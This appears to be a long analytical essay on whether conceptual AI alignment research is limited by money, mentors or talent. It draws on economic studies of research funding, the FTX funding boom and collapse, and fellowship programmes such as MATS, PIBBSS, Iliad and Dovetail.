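Extra funding can fail to produce much more research if there are too few people to hire. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers. Most research spending goes to pay, and the number of trained people changes little when spending rises, so much of the extra money went into higher wages. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research spending works might be 30 to 50% too high. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, aeronautical and electrical engineers gained from defence spending, while civil and mining engineers, whose work had little to do with defence,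 did not.

A little algebra gives the size of the problem. Suppose everyone in a field earns the same wage $w$, and the number of researchers $N$ grows in proportion to $w^{\varepsilon}$. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of supply, which measures how strongly people respond to pay. The budget is $B = wN$, so

$$N \propto B^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

If the budget doubles, the extra money divides like this:

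| Elasticity of supply | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

Funders who say that conceptual research is limited by researchers are describing something close to the top row. But the formula assumes that a funder has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person. When a fund is turning away good applicants, as the LTFF was in 2023, it can fund more people without raising anyone's pay.

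The elasticity also depends on how long one waits, because journalists can't become electrical engineers in a year but students can in several. Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000) that the United States had subsidized companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. His argument suggests that half of the critics' programme, more grants for qualified people, will not add many alignment researchers unless somebody also pays for the training.

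Higher pay may be useful in itself because conceptual researchers give up so much income to do this work. AI companies compete for some of the same people, and a raise could keep a good theorist in the field.

### The FTX boom and collapse

Funding for AI safety rose and fell suddenly in 2022, which is the closest thing the field has to an experiment. The money committed to effective altruism had already been growing by about 37% a year since 2015, and the number of people involved by 14%, according to figures that a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* took from 80,000 Hours. Then the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the Future Fund.

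According to another commenter there, the fund had a low bar and spread its money widely, so more projects started, and the prospect of funding probably drew in even more people than the grants themselves. The commenter thinks some of the projects should not have received money, but others were good ones that earlier funders had passed over because the applicants lacked connections or wrote poor proposals. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some promised grants never arrived, and some organisations were afraid to spend money they had received in case they had to return it. Other funders covered part of the loss. A few months later, several grant rounds received far more applications than they could handle, which the commenter attributes mainly to the people the boom had brought in.

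The first round of the Nonlinear Network, a group of donors, drew about 500 applications, and most applicants had not applied to other funders in effective altruism. According to the commenter who cited 80,000 Hours, by mid-2023 AI safety funding had been roughly flat for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year. If so, about 69% more researchers were sharing the same money, and average funding per researcher had fallen by about 41%.

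The boom is therefore evidence for the first links of the chain, since people heard about the money and turned up within months when it was easy to get. It gives no evidence about the later links, because nobody learns to do original work in agent foundations within months, and the money was gone before anyone could have finished learning. Any student who did begin the necessary years of study in 2022 would have learned in 2023 that the income might stop halfway.

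There are only scattered records of who came and who left. One reader of Wentworth's post had tried to get a job at established organisations, then a grant for independent research, and ended up at a company working to make AI more capable. Another decided against seeking funding and planned to do the research as a volunteer for at least six months. Two others had just entered the field, one from the self-driving car company Waymo and the other from Amazon, after layoffs at both companies. So part of the rise in applicants came from a bad year in the technology industry, not from FTX. The Waymo engineer and the volunteer both worked on interpretability, and none of the four mentioned agent foundations.

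### The end of MIRI's agent-foundations team

Conceptual researchers also lost their largest employer when MIRI closed its ten-person agent-foundations team in 2024. Lack of money may not have been the main reason. One forum commenter, who stressed that they did not speak for MIRI, thought that MIRI saw hope in almost no existing research and did not expect this to change soon. If so, another donor could not simply have paid MIRI to keep the team. A researcher MIRI had once supported said it had made important progress in agent foundations but was poorly organised and something of an echo chamber.

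The closure may have removed fewer than ten people from the field, since a count of organisations misses anyone who carried on alone. Its effect on newcomers is probably worse, because their career prospects changed even if every former member of the team found another grant. In 2020, a student who wanted to work on agent foundations could hope to join a team that had done it for years. By 2025, a student with the same interest would find a handful of small groups and a series of short stipends.

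### Whether jobs and grants penalise ambitious research

In a 2026 post, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that had not worked out. Braun wished the typical safety researcher were more ambitious, and wrote that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". In the discussion, Braun listed agent foundations among the ambitious directions worth trying.

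One commenter agreed in a reply that jobs pull people away, because so many are at AI companies, which want help with the problems that are important to them now. But the commenter did not think grants had the same bias. The commenter was also glad that people had tried agent foundations in the past, but did not want to encourage more of it. Someone with that view would see weak incentives to work on agent foundations as a sensible result of low expectations for it.

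Braun then clarified that grants for such work existed and that the post was not meant to blame grantmakers. Proposals without short-term milestones are hard to judge in any field. The larger difference was in pay. Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, could earn more than ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety research. If so, a funder could double such a researcher's stipend and still offer less than a fifth of what the company would pay.

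In response, Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year to people who knew the alignment literature well and were using mathematics to look for stronger guarantees of safety. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a year. Nadeau thought these grants put some limit on how strong the bias could be, but did not say they were enough, and said Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more.

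This is the best public evidence that a large funder now pays for mathematical work on alignment. The funding probably covers much more than conceptual research in the narrow sense, since $40 million would pay 400 people $100,000 each for a year, and only a few dozen do conceptual work full time. Some of the money had not yet been paid out, and Nadeau did not list the grants.

Nadeau has said separately that after the foundation hired a colleague who understood theory and interpretability, the colleague funded dozens of projects. Nadeau believes that many of the people running them would not have entered the field without the grants. Nadeau saw the applications, but gives no count of these people and made the claim while arguing that more people should become grantmakers.

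Other participants in Braun's discussion thought incentives mattered less. One said the best way to get more people doing ambitious research was to do ambitious work good enough that others would want to follow. Another worried that ambition often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting questions they can't yet see how to scale up. A third wrote that the post's praise would not cover anyone's living costs.

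A few people do take up theory despite better offers. In *Returning to ARC*, the incoming head of the Alignment Research Center writes that the safety community undervalues ambitious theoretical work and describes "passing up so many other options" to lead it. The centre was hiring researchers at the time. Someone with that many options can take that risk, but a recent graduate often can't. A critic of one large funder reports meeting two people who took jobs in research they didn't think mattered, because those were the jobs available, and had more or less burned out.

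### Wentworth's case against fast money

John Wentworth thinks that some kinds of funding would make the field worse. In a discussion of government money in the comments on his 2023 post, he compared alignment with cancer research. He argued that cancer treatments pass clinical trials less often than other treatments, and that cancer research might lose little of its benefit if its funding were cut to a tenth.

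Wentworth worried that a field's typical researchers set its standards. In psychology, the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but the typical psychologist did not, and results that nobody could replicate became famous. If a government put $100 billion a year into alignment, Wentworth expected more than 90% of the field to become projects that were nominally relevant but useless. Good researchers would then have trouble finding each other, newcomers would learn from the wrong people, and an outsider who consulted a random expert would usually get bad advice.

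An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a field has 40 people, 30 of whom can recognise useful work, and three randomly chosen referees judge each proposal by majority vote. The chance that at least two of the three can recognise useful work is about 84%. If easy funding then attracts 80 more people who can't, the chance falls to about 16%, even though the original 30 all remain.

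Wentworth later argued that something like this had already happened without large amounts of government money. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under the streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, work on easy problems had won the competition for the field's attention, and his hope that researchers would soon agree on alignment's problems and methods was "basically dead". One reader attributed this to AI companies hiring good engineers, who can make immediate progress on a well-defined task and seldom have to ask whether it matters for a much more capable system. The critics also argue that jobs influence which topics researchers study, so they and Wentworth agree about how money shapes a field but disagree about whether more of it would help.

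Several people disputed the argument. One commenter cited mathematics in France, which has an unusually large number of secure, publicly funded research posts for its size and, by the commenter's count, has won 13 of 66 Fields medals, against 15 for the far larger United States. The commenter added that Wentworth's work was much closer to mathematics than to cancer research. Another reader replied that anyone can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper may contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. Another counterexample was machine learning, a huge and largely public field that still makes progress, perhaps because experiments work or fail and the top conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. Wentworth answered that feedback is worst on the problems that could be fatal, since people can see the other problems coming and fix them.

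*AI safety undervalues founders* gives a more practical reply, which is that a field can invite many people in and still keep strict standards for research grants and advanced training. In the invented example, only the original 30 would act as referees, so the 80 newcomers would not make the judging worse. This works as long as the funder knows who the 30 are. Wentworth granted that funders had so far mostly understood the problem well enough to direct money to useful work. Another participant thought that most funders relied on superficial signs.

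The funding studies do not settle whether fast money would dilute the field, but they narrow down how it could. The money would have to attract many weak researchers and few strong ones, which in Goolsbee's terms means that the supply of people willing to call their work alignment is elastic and the supply of able people is not. That is plausible in a field with no degree and no agreed tests, but much less plausible for a modest number of three-year posts that experienced theorists fill one at a time. The NIH's experience also suggests that many people who follow the money would leave when it stopped, which would limit both the harm and the benefit. ACSH reports that the NIH's targeted grants produced more papers of about the same quality, so paying scientists to change topic did not visibly lower standards there.

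All these fields, however, had journals, universities and experiments that could expose bad work. Bol and colleagues could judge their winners by citations because citations are a meaningful measure of research in an established science. In a field of a few dozen people who mostly cite one another, citations would partly reflect friendships. If weak work took over conceptual alignment research, the field's publication figures might well improve.

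Funders could test the critics' argument by following applicants they narrowly accept and narrowly reject, as the Dutch study did. The LTFF's 2023 records would be a good start, because that year the fund held back grants it had already judged worth making. But a study would need about 105 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a gap in reapplication rates as large as the Dutch one. That is several times the number of people who do conceptual alignment research, so the study would have to cover all of AI safety.

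## Mentorship and training as limits on growth

A newcomer with a secure stipend still has to learn how to do conceptual research, and papers teach only part of it. A good mathematics student can read *Corrigibility* and check the proofs, but needs a different skill to notice that an agent with no reason to interfere with its shutdown button may still build helpers that ignore the button. The same skill lets a researcher suspect that a new definition will fail in a similar way before spending a year on it.

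Researchers often call this skill research taste. The fellowship programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It describes taste as the ability to pick promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance, and calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Abram Demski, who supervises agent-foundations fellows at MATS, wants people strong in "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", according to the programme's description of its theory track. A brilliant mathematician with no philosophical skill could produce proofs but might not know which assumptions and theorems were worth having.

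A theorist may need someone who has seen similar ideas fail to tell them that an idea is wrong, whereas an experimenter can often learn this from a failed experiment. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann recalled many intriguing lines of theory that led nowhere because they lacked any such check. Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

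Teachers can put some of the training in writing. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, has released the materials from its month-long course. They include mathematical exercises with solutions, according to the announcement on David Udell's page. But because the exercises supply the questions, they don't teach newcomers to choose their own, which is the part newcomers find hardest to learn alone.

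In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety for MATS. They call strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments "Connectors". Their interviewees repeatedly said that to fully develop their skills, Connectors need people to argue with regularly, as well as study and experiments. Most of the people worth arguing with are short of time and work in offices that outsiders can't enter.

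### How quickly mentors can multiply

Here is an invented example. A field has 10 mentors, and each takes on two trainees for three years. Half of the trainees stay in the field, and 40% of those who stay become mentors as soon as they finish. Meanwhile one of the original mentors leaves. The 20 trainees therefore produce 10 researchers, including 4 new mentors, and the field ends up with 13 mentors. In general, the number of mentors grows every $T$ years by a factor of

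$$G = 1 - d + k\,s\,b,$$

where $T$ is the length of the training, $k$ the number of trainees per mentor, $s$ the share of trainees who stay, $b$ the share of those who become mentors, and $d$ the share of existing mentors who leave. Doubling takes $T \ln 2 / \ln G$ years.

| Change to the example | Mentors after three years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7.9 |
| No mentor leaves | 14 | 6.2 |
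| 75% of trainees stay | 15 | 5.1 |
| Each mentor takes three trainees | 15 | 5.1 |
| Each mentor takes three trainees and 75% stay | 18 | 3.5 |
| Each mentor takes four trainees, but only 15% of those who stay become mentors | 12 | 11.4 |

Money can change several of these numbers. Secure jobs would persuade more trainees to stay and more mentors to keep teaching. An assistant could free a mentor to take a third trainee, and a stipend shortens the training of anyone who would otherwise study in the evenings. The judgement that makes somebody worth learning from is much harder to buy. In the last row, each mentor teaches twice as many people, but less well, and growth slows. In the original example, if only one in ten of those who stayed became a mentor, the new mentors would only replace the one who left, and the number of mentors would never double.

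This field would also look rich. At $60,000 a year each, the 20 trainees cost $1.2 million a year. A donor who offered $10 million a year could pay all of them, pay each mentor $150,000 and still have more than $7 million left. Like Fund B in the earlier example, the field would have money to spare but could still grow faster with years of steady spending on jobs and mentors' time.

The interviews from late 2025 suggest that technical AI safety as a whole has this problem. MATS reports that senior people who can supervise others are scarce even where there is money to hire juniors, and that each can mentor only a few people before quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, which leaves promising beginners with nowhere to learn.

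MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* also provides a little evidence about theory in particular. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 75 applicants who had chosen the theory track, and 36 of them got offers. Mentors may have had doubts about some of the other 39, and some of the 75 may have impressed mentors in other subjects, since applicants could choose several tracks. Still, mentors evidently saw more people they might have taken than MATS had places for.

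### Evidence from German mathematics in the 1930s

The effect of good teachers is hard to measure because the best students choose the best departments. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by studying a change that students had not chosen. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, mostly because they were Jewish. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many departments lost none. The dismissed professors made up 18% of the total but accounted for 47% of the profession's output, weighted by citations.

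Waldinger followed all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He compared changes in students' results between departments where the dismissals lowered faculty quality and other departments. He measured a department's faculty quality by how often, on average, other researchers cited its professors' work published before the dismissals. The last column gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality.

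| Outcome for PhD students | All students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects were very large and lasted for whole careers. The students were already highly selected, since only about 8% of mathematics students in Germany went on to a PhD.

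But the study doesn't isolate mentorship, because eminent professors also have useful contacts and write influential references. Times Higher Education reports that the dismissals did the most harm to students whose supervisors were highly cited. Some of that harm could have come from losing any supervisor halfway through a thesis. German mathematicians also agreed on what good mathematics was. In a preparadigmatic field, a student may depend even more on a teacher's taste, but nobody can be sure that taste is good.

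A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to look at established scientists. The quality of professors' departments did not affect their productivity, but the quality of their co-authors did. If that carries over to alignment, a student needs a good department or something like it, while an experienced mathematician entering the field may need only a good collaborator.

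### Refine and the search for new research directions

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture tried to produce conceptual researchers through an incubator called Refine. Adam Shimi, who ran it, looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking and tried to help them develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

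Shimi blamed Refine's design more than its participants. Conjecture had advertised mainly on sites connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, so it attracted similar people and had no chance of finding, for example, a linguist. It also hadn't selected hard enough for people who could bear the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas and learn from mistakes. Shimi thought mentors' later feedback would have been much more useful if Refine had started with a survey of the field and a sustained effort to find holes in participants' understanding of the problem.

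By other measures the programme did fairly well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said Refine was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. The strict score is also weak evidence about training in general, because even if each participant had a one in ten chance of founding a new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. One commenter noted that Refine, unlike MATS, did not match each participant with a mentor, so its result isn't evidence against close mentorship.

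Conjecture planned no second cohort of Refine. Shimi thought that MATS was doing the job well, that running Refine properly would take more effort, and that his own research plan was more valuable. In the arithmetic above, he would count among the mentors who leave. People with enough research taste to train others usually have research they would rather do, so funding them to teach may mean losing some of that research.

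### What MATS offers a theorist

The 2024 interviews suggest why beginners in conceptual research struggle to find jobs. Safety teams at large AI companies and small nonprofits mostly wanted people who run experiments quickly, whom yams and colleagues call Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted managers. Few organisations wanted another Connector without a strong record, partly because many small ones exist to pursue a founder's ideas. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys'" whose ideas were not very good. Funders of independent research said there were plenty of talented applicants, but they preferred proposals in a few existing directions to many speculative new ones.

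In 2024 the field had too many inexperienced conceptual thinkers for the jobs available and too few experienced ones, and hardly anyone funded the years it takes to gain that experience. A reader of work by yams and colleagues objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work.

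MATS gives some of these people a mentor. It asks for "deep mathematical maturity" in its theory track, which covers agent foundations, formal models of trust, the theory of neural networks and the moral status of AI systems. By default, each of Demski's fellows gets an hour alone with him and a two-hour group meeting every week, or 10 hours of individual attention and 20 in a group over ten weeks. The Alignment Research Center offers at least an hour of mentoring a week, and often two or three, and its fellows typically spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. By comparison, the doctoral students in Waldinger's study spent about three years on a dissertation.

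A place in the summer 2026 MATS programme cost at least $27,000, with $15,000 for the stipend and $12,000 for computing. That excludes housing, meals, travel and a research manager's time. MATS says that 446 people have gone through the programme in four years and that about 80% of former fellows now work directly in AI safety or security. MATS also reports a survey of former fellows in which 49% were working or interning on alignment and related research and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was doing "prosaic agent foundations" with a team at MIRI.

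These figures don't separate theorists from everyone else, and they have no comparison group. MATS picks motivated people, many of whom would have found safety work anyway. Its 2025 survey received replies from 123 former fellows. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warns in its analysis that successful people were more likely to reply. A better résumé may also help one person get a job that somebody equally able would have taken, without increasing the number of good researchers.

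MATS could make a comparison like the one in the Dutch grant study by following the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 and the people on its 63-person waiting list who never got a place. The second group would still be slightly weaker on average, because mentors had ranked them lower.

Thomas Larsen, who later evaluated grants at EA Funds, estimated that he learned at least three times as fast in MATS as he would have alone. His mentors were John Wentworth and Nate Soares, two leading conceptual researchers. According to MATS, he would otherwise have studied a branch of alignment mathematics because he liked it, without his own view of what was important. This is close to the kind of learning that the mentorship explanation predicts, though the estimate is one person's guess. Larsen now works at the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts, so trainees can also use what they learn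 outside conceptual research.

Mentors also spend time deciding whom to teach. MATS (2026) analysed its selection process and found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A programming test predicted who got in but not how well they did. People interviewed in 2024 thought the most reliable way to identify a good Connector was to have several experts talk with the candidate over weeks.

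### Bringing in researchers from other fields

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, doesn't think the program is the right place to train Connectors. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that Connectors need 12 to 24 months to develop, while MATS lasts ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chooses people who suit established mentors, not people with original research ideas. Kidd funded PIBBSS because it took more risks and gave Connectors long-term support as they developed.

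PIBBSS looks for academics who already know how to do research and helps them apply it to AI safety. Kidd's examples of success were Adam Shai, who used a theory from physics to study how neural networks represent the world; Martín Soto, who worked on decision theory; and Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who proposed making AI companies liable for long-term harm. Kidd admitted that he couldn't really evaluate such speculative research. Ammann had not been entirely happy with PIBBSS's research after its first two years, and the programme moved towards theory that researchers could test on real systems.

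The number of mentors grows much faster with this approach, because experienced researchers need less training. Suppose each mentor in the earlier example works with one experienced researcher for a year, instead of two students for three years, and the other shares stay the same. The number of mentors then doubles in about four and a half years instead of eight. Shai has come close to following this path. In 2026 he and his colleague Paul Riechers were mentors in the MATS theory track, where they taught newcomers their theory of neural networks.

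Both programmes can claim some credit for that success. Kidd lists Shai's work among PIBBSS's achievements, and MATS lists Simplex, which Shai and Riechers founded, among the organisations its fellows co-founded. Adding up the programmes' successes would therefore count it twice. The work is also much closer to experiments on neural networks than agent foundations is, so it is weak evidence about whether an outsider could learn to judge definitions of agency as quickly.

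Outsiders are also hard to recruit. Researchers mostly apply to work on topics close to their own, as Myers found for biomedical scientists, and Shimi noted that even PIBBSS had trouble attracting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025) offered academics a way to try alignment research with less commitment, by working with an established mentor for six weeks. Exceptional applicants who had to keep their university jobs could take part remotely.

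### New programmes for mathematicians

Iliad instead started with a course, a month-long Intensive that covers topics from learning theory to agent foundations. Students who do very well can move on to a three-month Fellowship, which Iliad runs with PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence) and in which each student works with a mentor. For the course, Iliad mainly looks for mathematical ability, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Mathematical ability is only one of the two skills Demski wants, so the course and the mentors have to teach much of the other.

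Alex Altair's Dovetail is smaller and works only on agent foundations. Altair advertised its first fellowship in September 2024. According to Dovetail, the fellowship lasted three months and went well enough for him to extend it by four more months. The main visible results were a website and a series of posts, including explanations of existing work. Altair noticed that applicants tended to be people who already knew agent foundations or people who seemed to be applying to everything related to AI, which suggests that few able mathematicians outside the field had heard of the fellowship.

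In 2025 a grant from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency let Dovetail offer fellowships of up to a year, the minimum Kidd thinks a Connector needs. Some of those fellows proved new results. In one of the closing talks listed by Dovetail, Santiago Cifuentes presented an extension of a theorem that any sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its world. The extension also covers agents that see only part of that world. A year of mentoring was evidently enough for some people to do original mathematics, but it will take longer to learn whether they can choose good problems without help.

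| Programme | Length | Support for each person | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (2026), autumn | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel | Individual mentor |
| PIBBSS residency, 2026 | 6 weeks | $6,000–15,000 | Established mentor |
| Iliad Intensive, 2026 | 1 month | $5,000, office space and some meals | Taught course |
| *Iliad Fellowship* (2026) | 3 months | $6,000 a month | Established mentor |
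| Dovetail (2025) | 10 weeks, extendable to a year | Funded by the government grant | Two leaders for 4–6 people |

A year at the Iliad Fellowship's rate would cost $72,000 per person, so $10 million would support almost 140 people. With two leaders for every five people, as at Dovetail, those 140 would need 56 leaders. That could be more people than now do conceptual research full time.

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar for 30 people in 2026, tried to reduce its reliance on mentors. They believed that there were too few good mentors and that having a single mentor discouraged independence. Participants used an app to list topics they could explain, and learned mostly from one another. At first they kept trying to guess what output the organisers secretly wanted. They did this less after the organisers told them plainly that the month was for ambitious theory and that nobody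 expected significant progress by the end.

A month after the AFFINE seminar, participants rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. These ratings were self-reported, and the organisers put little weight on them. The seminar also had 19 mentors, though some came only briefly, so it didn't test whether people can learn without experts. One of its speakers, Demski, also teaches at MATS. If new programmes rely on the same few experts, they may add little mentoring to the field.

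### What would count against the mentorship explanation

Shimi wanted Refine to produce more people like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes. When he had the idea, most of the training programmes did not exist or were not well established, so these five had largely become conceptual researchers without them. This is good evidence that people can become conceptual researchers without a fellowship, but weaker evidence that they can do so without mentorship, because a colleague or a persistent critic online can do much of what a mentor does.

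The case that mentorship limits growth would be weaker if most leading contributors had done important work before they had regular contact with anyone experienced. Even then, we would need to know how many people had tried with and without mentors. Suppose 1,000 people study alone and 5 become leading researchers, while 50 people have mentors and 5 of them do. Half of the leaders would be self-taught, but if the two groups started out equally able, having a mentor would still have made success 20 times as likely. People who study alone and give up leave no record, so looking only at those who succeeded makes succeeding alone seem easier than it is.

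If mentors had free places but turned applicants away because nobody was good enough, a shortage of able people would be limiting growth, not a shortage of mentors. Iliad's expansion may soon provide other evidence. One of its team, who posts as self embedded agent, announced three more Fellowship cohorts for 2026, citing the number and quality of applicants. If Iliad finds good mentors for all three cohorts at such short notice, mentors were less scarce than the 2025 interviews suggest, and funding more places could have produced more researchers sooner.

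## Whether large sums can buy established scientists or AI research labour

Students take years to become researchers, so a donor who wants results soon might prefer to hire people who are already excellent. A leading mathematician already knows how to prove theorems, and AI safety funders can now afford to outbid a university. The forum post *Have You Tried Hiring People?* suggests raising salaries until enough qualified people apply.

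In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that funders "cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" and expect great alignment work.

### Yudkowsky's argument

One reason Yudkowsky gives is that famous scientists mostly made their names in fields where they soon found out whether a result was right, and they may do worse without that check. Another is that they chose fields where their talent would be visible, even if humanity needed it elsewhere. He also considers it essential to be able to notice a fatal difficulty before anyone has argued that it exists, and says that this ability is rare in any group and that he doesn't know how to teach it.

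He adds that such recruits would probably not know where the real difficulties were, and could not tell good alignment work from bad. He says their funders couldn't either unless he checked everything himself, which he lacks the stamina to do. He expected a billion dollars spent on AI safety to produce "mostly noise". This claim is stronger than a funder's remark that few good people apply, because it means neither higher pay nor more grantmakers would help much.

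The argument from career choice is weak. Someone who became a number theorist in 2005 could hardly have chosen alignment instead, because the field had almost no jobs. Rarity also matters less than it seems, because an ability that is rare among great mathematicians can still be more common among them than among current grant applicants. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, giving better odds to very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are in their twenties. He also writes that in a world that survived, half of the people heading for string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress, so he evidently thinks some theorists from other fields could do the work.

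The lack of quick feedback is a more serious problem. A definition of a safe agent can lead to many theorems and still describe no machine that anyone will build, so theorems are a weaker test of concepts in alignment than in mathematics. This is a difficulty even for mathematicians famous for inventing the right concepts. One forum reader proposed Peter Scholze, who has repeatedly brought order to areas of mathematics that lacked an agreed approach, but other mathematicians could judge his definitions by the theorems that followed from them.

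Offering researchers large sums might be worthwhile even if most of them would fail. Suppose a donor pays 20 people $5 million each, and each has a 5% chance of making an important contribution. The donor spends $100 million and gets one contribution on average, with a 36% chance of getting none. If each person's chance is only 0.5%, a contribution costs $1 billion on average. Nobody has measured this chance, and a funder who can't recognise good work would not learn it by making the payments.

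Yudkowsky has slightly more hope for large payments made after the work is done. One funder would credibly promise to reward anyone who produced good alignment research, and others could support people who seemed likely to produce it. The funder promising the reward would not have to predict who would succeed, and could wait while critics attacked the result. But the reward would have to be very large. If three years of a researcher's time cost $600,000 and the chance of success is 2%, a backer would need a reward of $30 million to break even on average, or $60 million if the judges would overlook half of all good work.

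### Offers to mathematicians

Greg Colbourn developed a version of the direct offer between November 2021 and November 2022. He proposed a prestigious fellowship that would pay about $5 million for a year's work on alignment, perhaps to any winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He was about to publish the proposal when FTX collapsed. By the time he published it, in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023), he thought it was too late for this to be the best plan and preferred a worldwide halt to developing AI with general human-level abilities.

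People who discuss large offers to established scientists usually have Terence Tao in mind. When a reader asked about hiring him, Yudkowsky replied that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he wanted to work on the problem. But he said every adviser had told him that money can't make people of that ability work on something that doesn't interest them, and that experience with university professors had confirmed it. Another participant knew of offers above $500,000 a year to leading researchers, but said few people had received one. Most went to academics in machine learning and computer science, who often get such offers and frequently refuse them. The participant said a mathematician might be more open to an offer or might take it as a bribe.

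These recollections include no names or numbers, so they are weak evidence about what mathematicians would do. Someone at MIRI reportedly gave another explanation, that AI safety had no good mathematical questions ready for an outsider to work on. If so, formulating clearer questions might achieve more than offering higher salaries.

One mathematician of this rank, Jacob Tsimerman, did turn to AI safety in 2026. He won a Fields Medal that July, at 38. He told Quanta Magazine (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026) that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students, and he thinks mathematicians could help prove that large systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. He then left the University of Toronto for OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won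 math’s highest prize*. The podcast TOE says he joined the company's safety team temporarily.

Tsimerman says he entered alignment research because of AI's progress and the size of the risk. His case doesn't show that a large offer would have persuaded him a few years earlier, and he hasn't been in the field long enough to show whether a great problem-solver can also choose good alignment problems.

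### What the Alignment Project paid for

The British government's Alignment Project tried to attract established scientists more cheaply, by asking them to apply what they already knew. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes cryptography, complexity theory and game theory, and says the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. UK AISI also invited people who "may have never considered this topic before". Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Even the largest was far below Yudkowsky's $5 million and had to cover a whole project.

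The eminent economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect what people do, joined anyway. UK AISI says that they and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying what they call memory design, because developers can decide what an AI system remembers. For example, a developer could erase a system's memory between two tests, which an employer can't do to an employee.

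At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. Today's optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will find. Their optimisers' behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test whether this helps developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. A third award went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

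The economists' project is the closest of the three to agent foundations, because it uses mathematics to study how an agent responds to incentives. But it starts from existing economic theory and is meant to guide the companies and governments that manage AI systems. It doesn't address what an agent is or what happens to its goals when it rewrites itself. The Stanford project combines theory with experiments on neural networks, and LawZero's project is mostly a design for a working system.

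So a funder can attract first-rate theorists with ordinary academic grants if the topic is close to their own, as Myers's study of biomedical scientists would predict. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint that people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, since researchers who bring their own methods will look for problems that suit them. Only someone who understands both the economics and the alignment problem can judge whether Bergemann and Morris have found an important problem.

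The programme was large for its time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year at around $12 million. When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it planned to open another round that summer. It now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Scientists who took up alignment research for a single grant may return to their old subjects when it ends.

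### Resolution's $160 million

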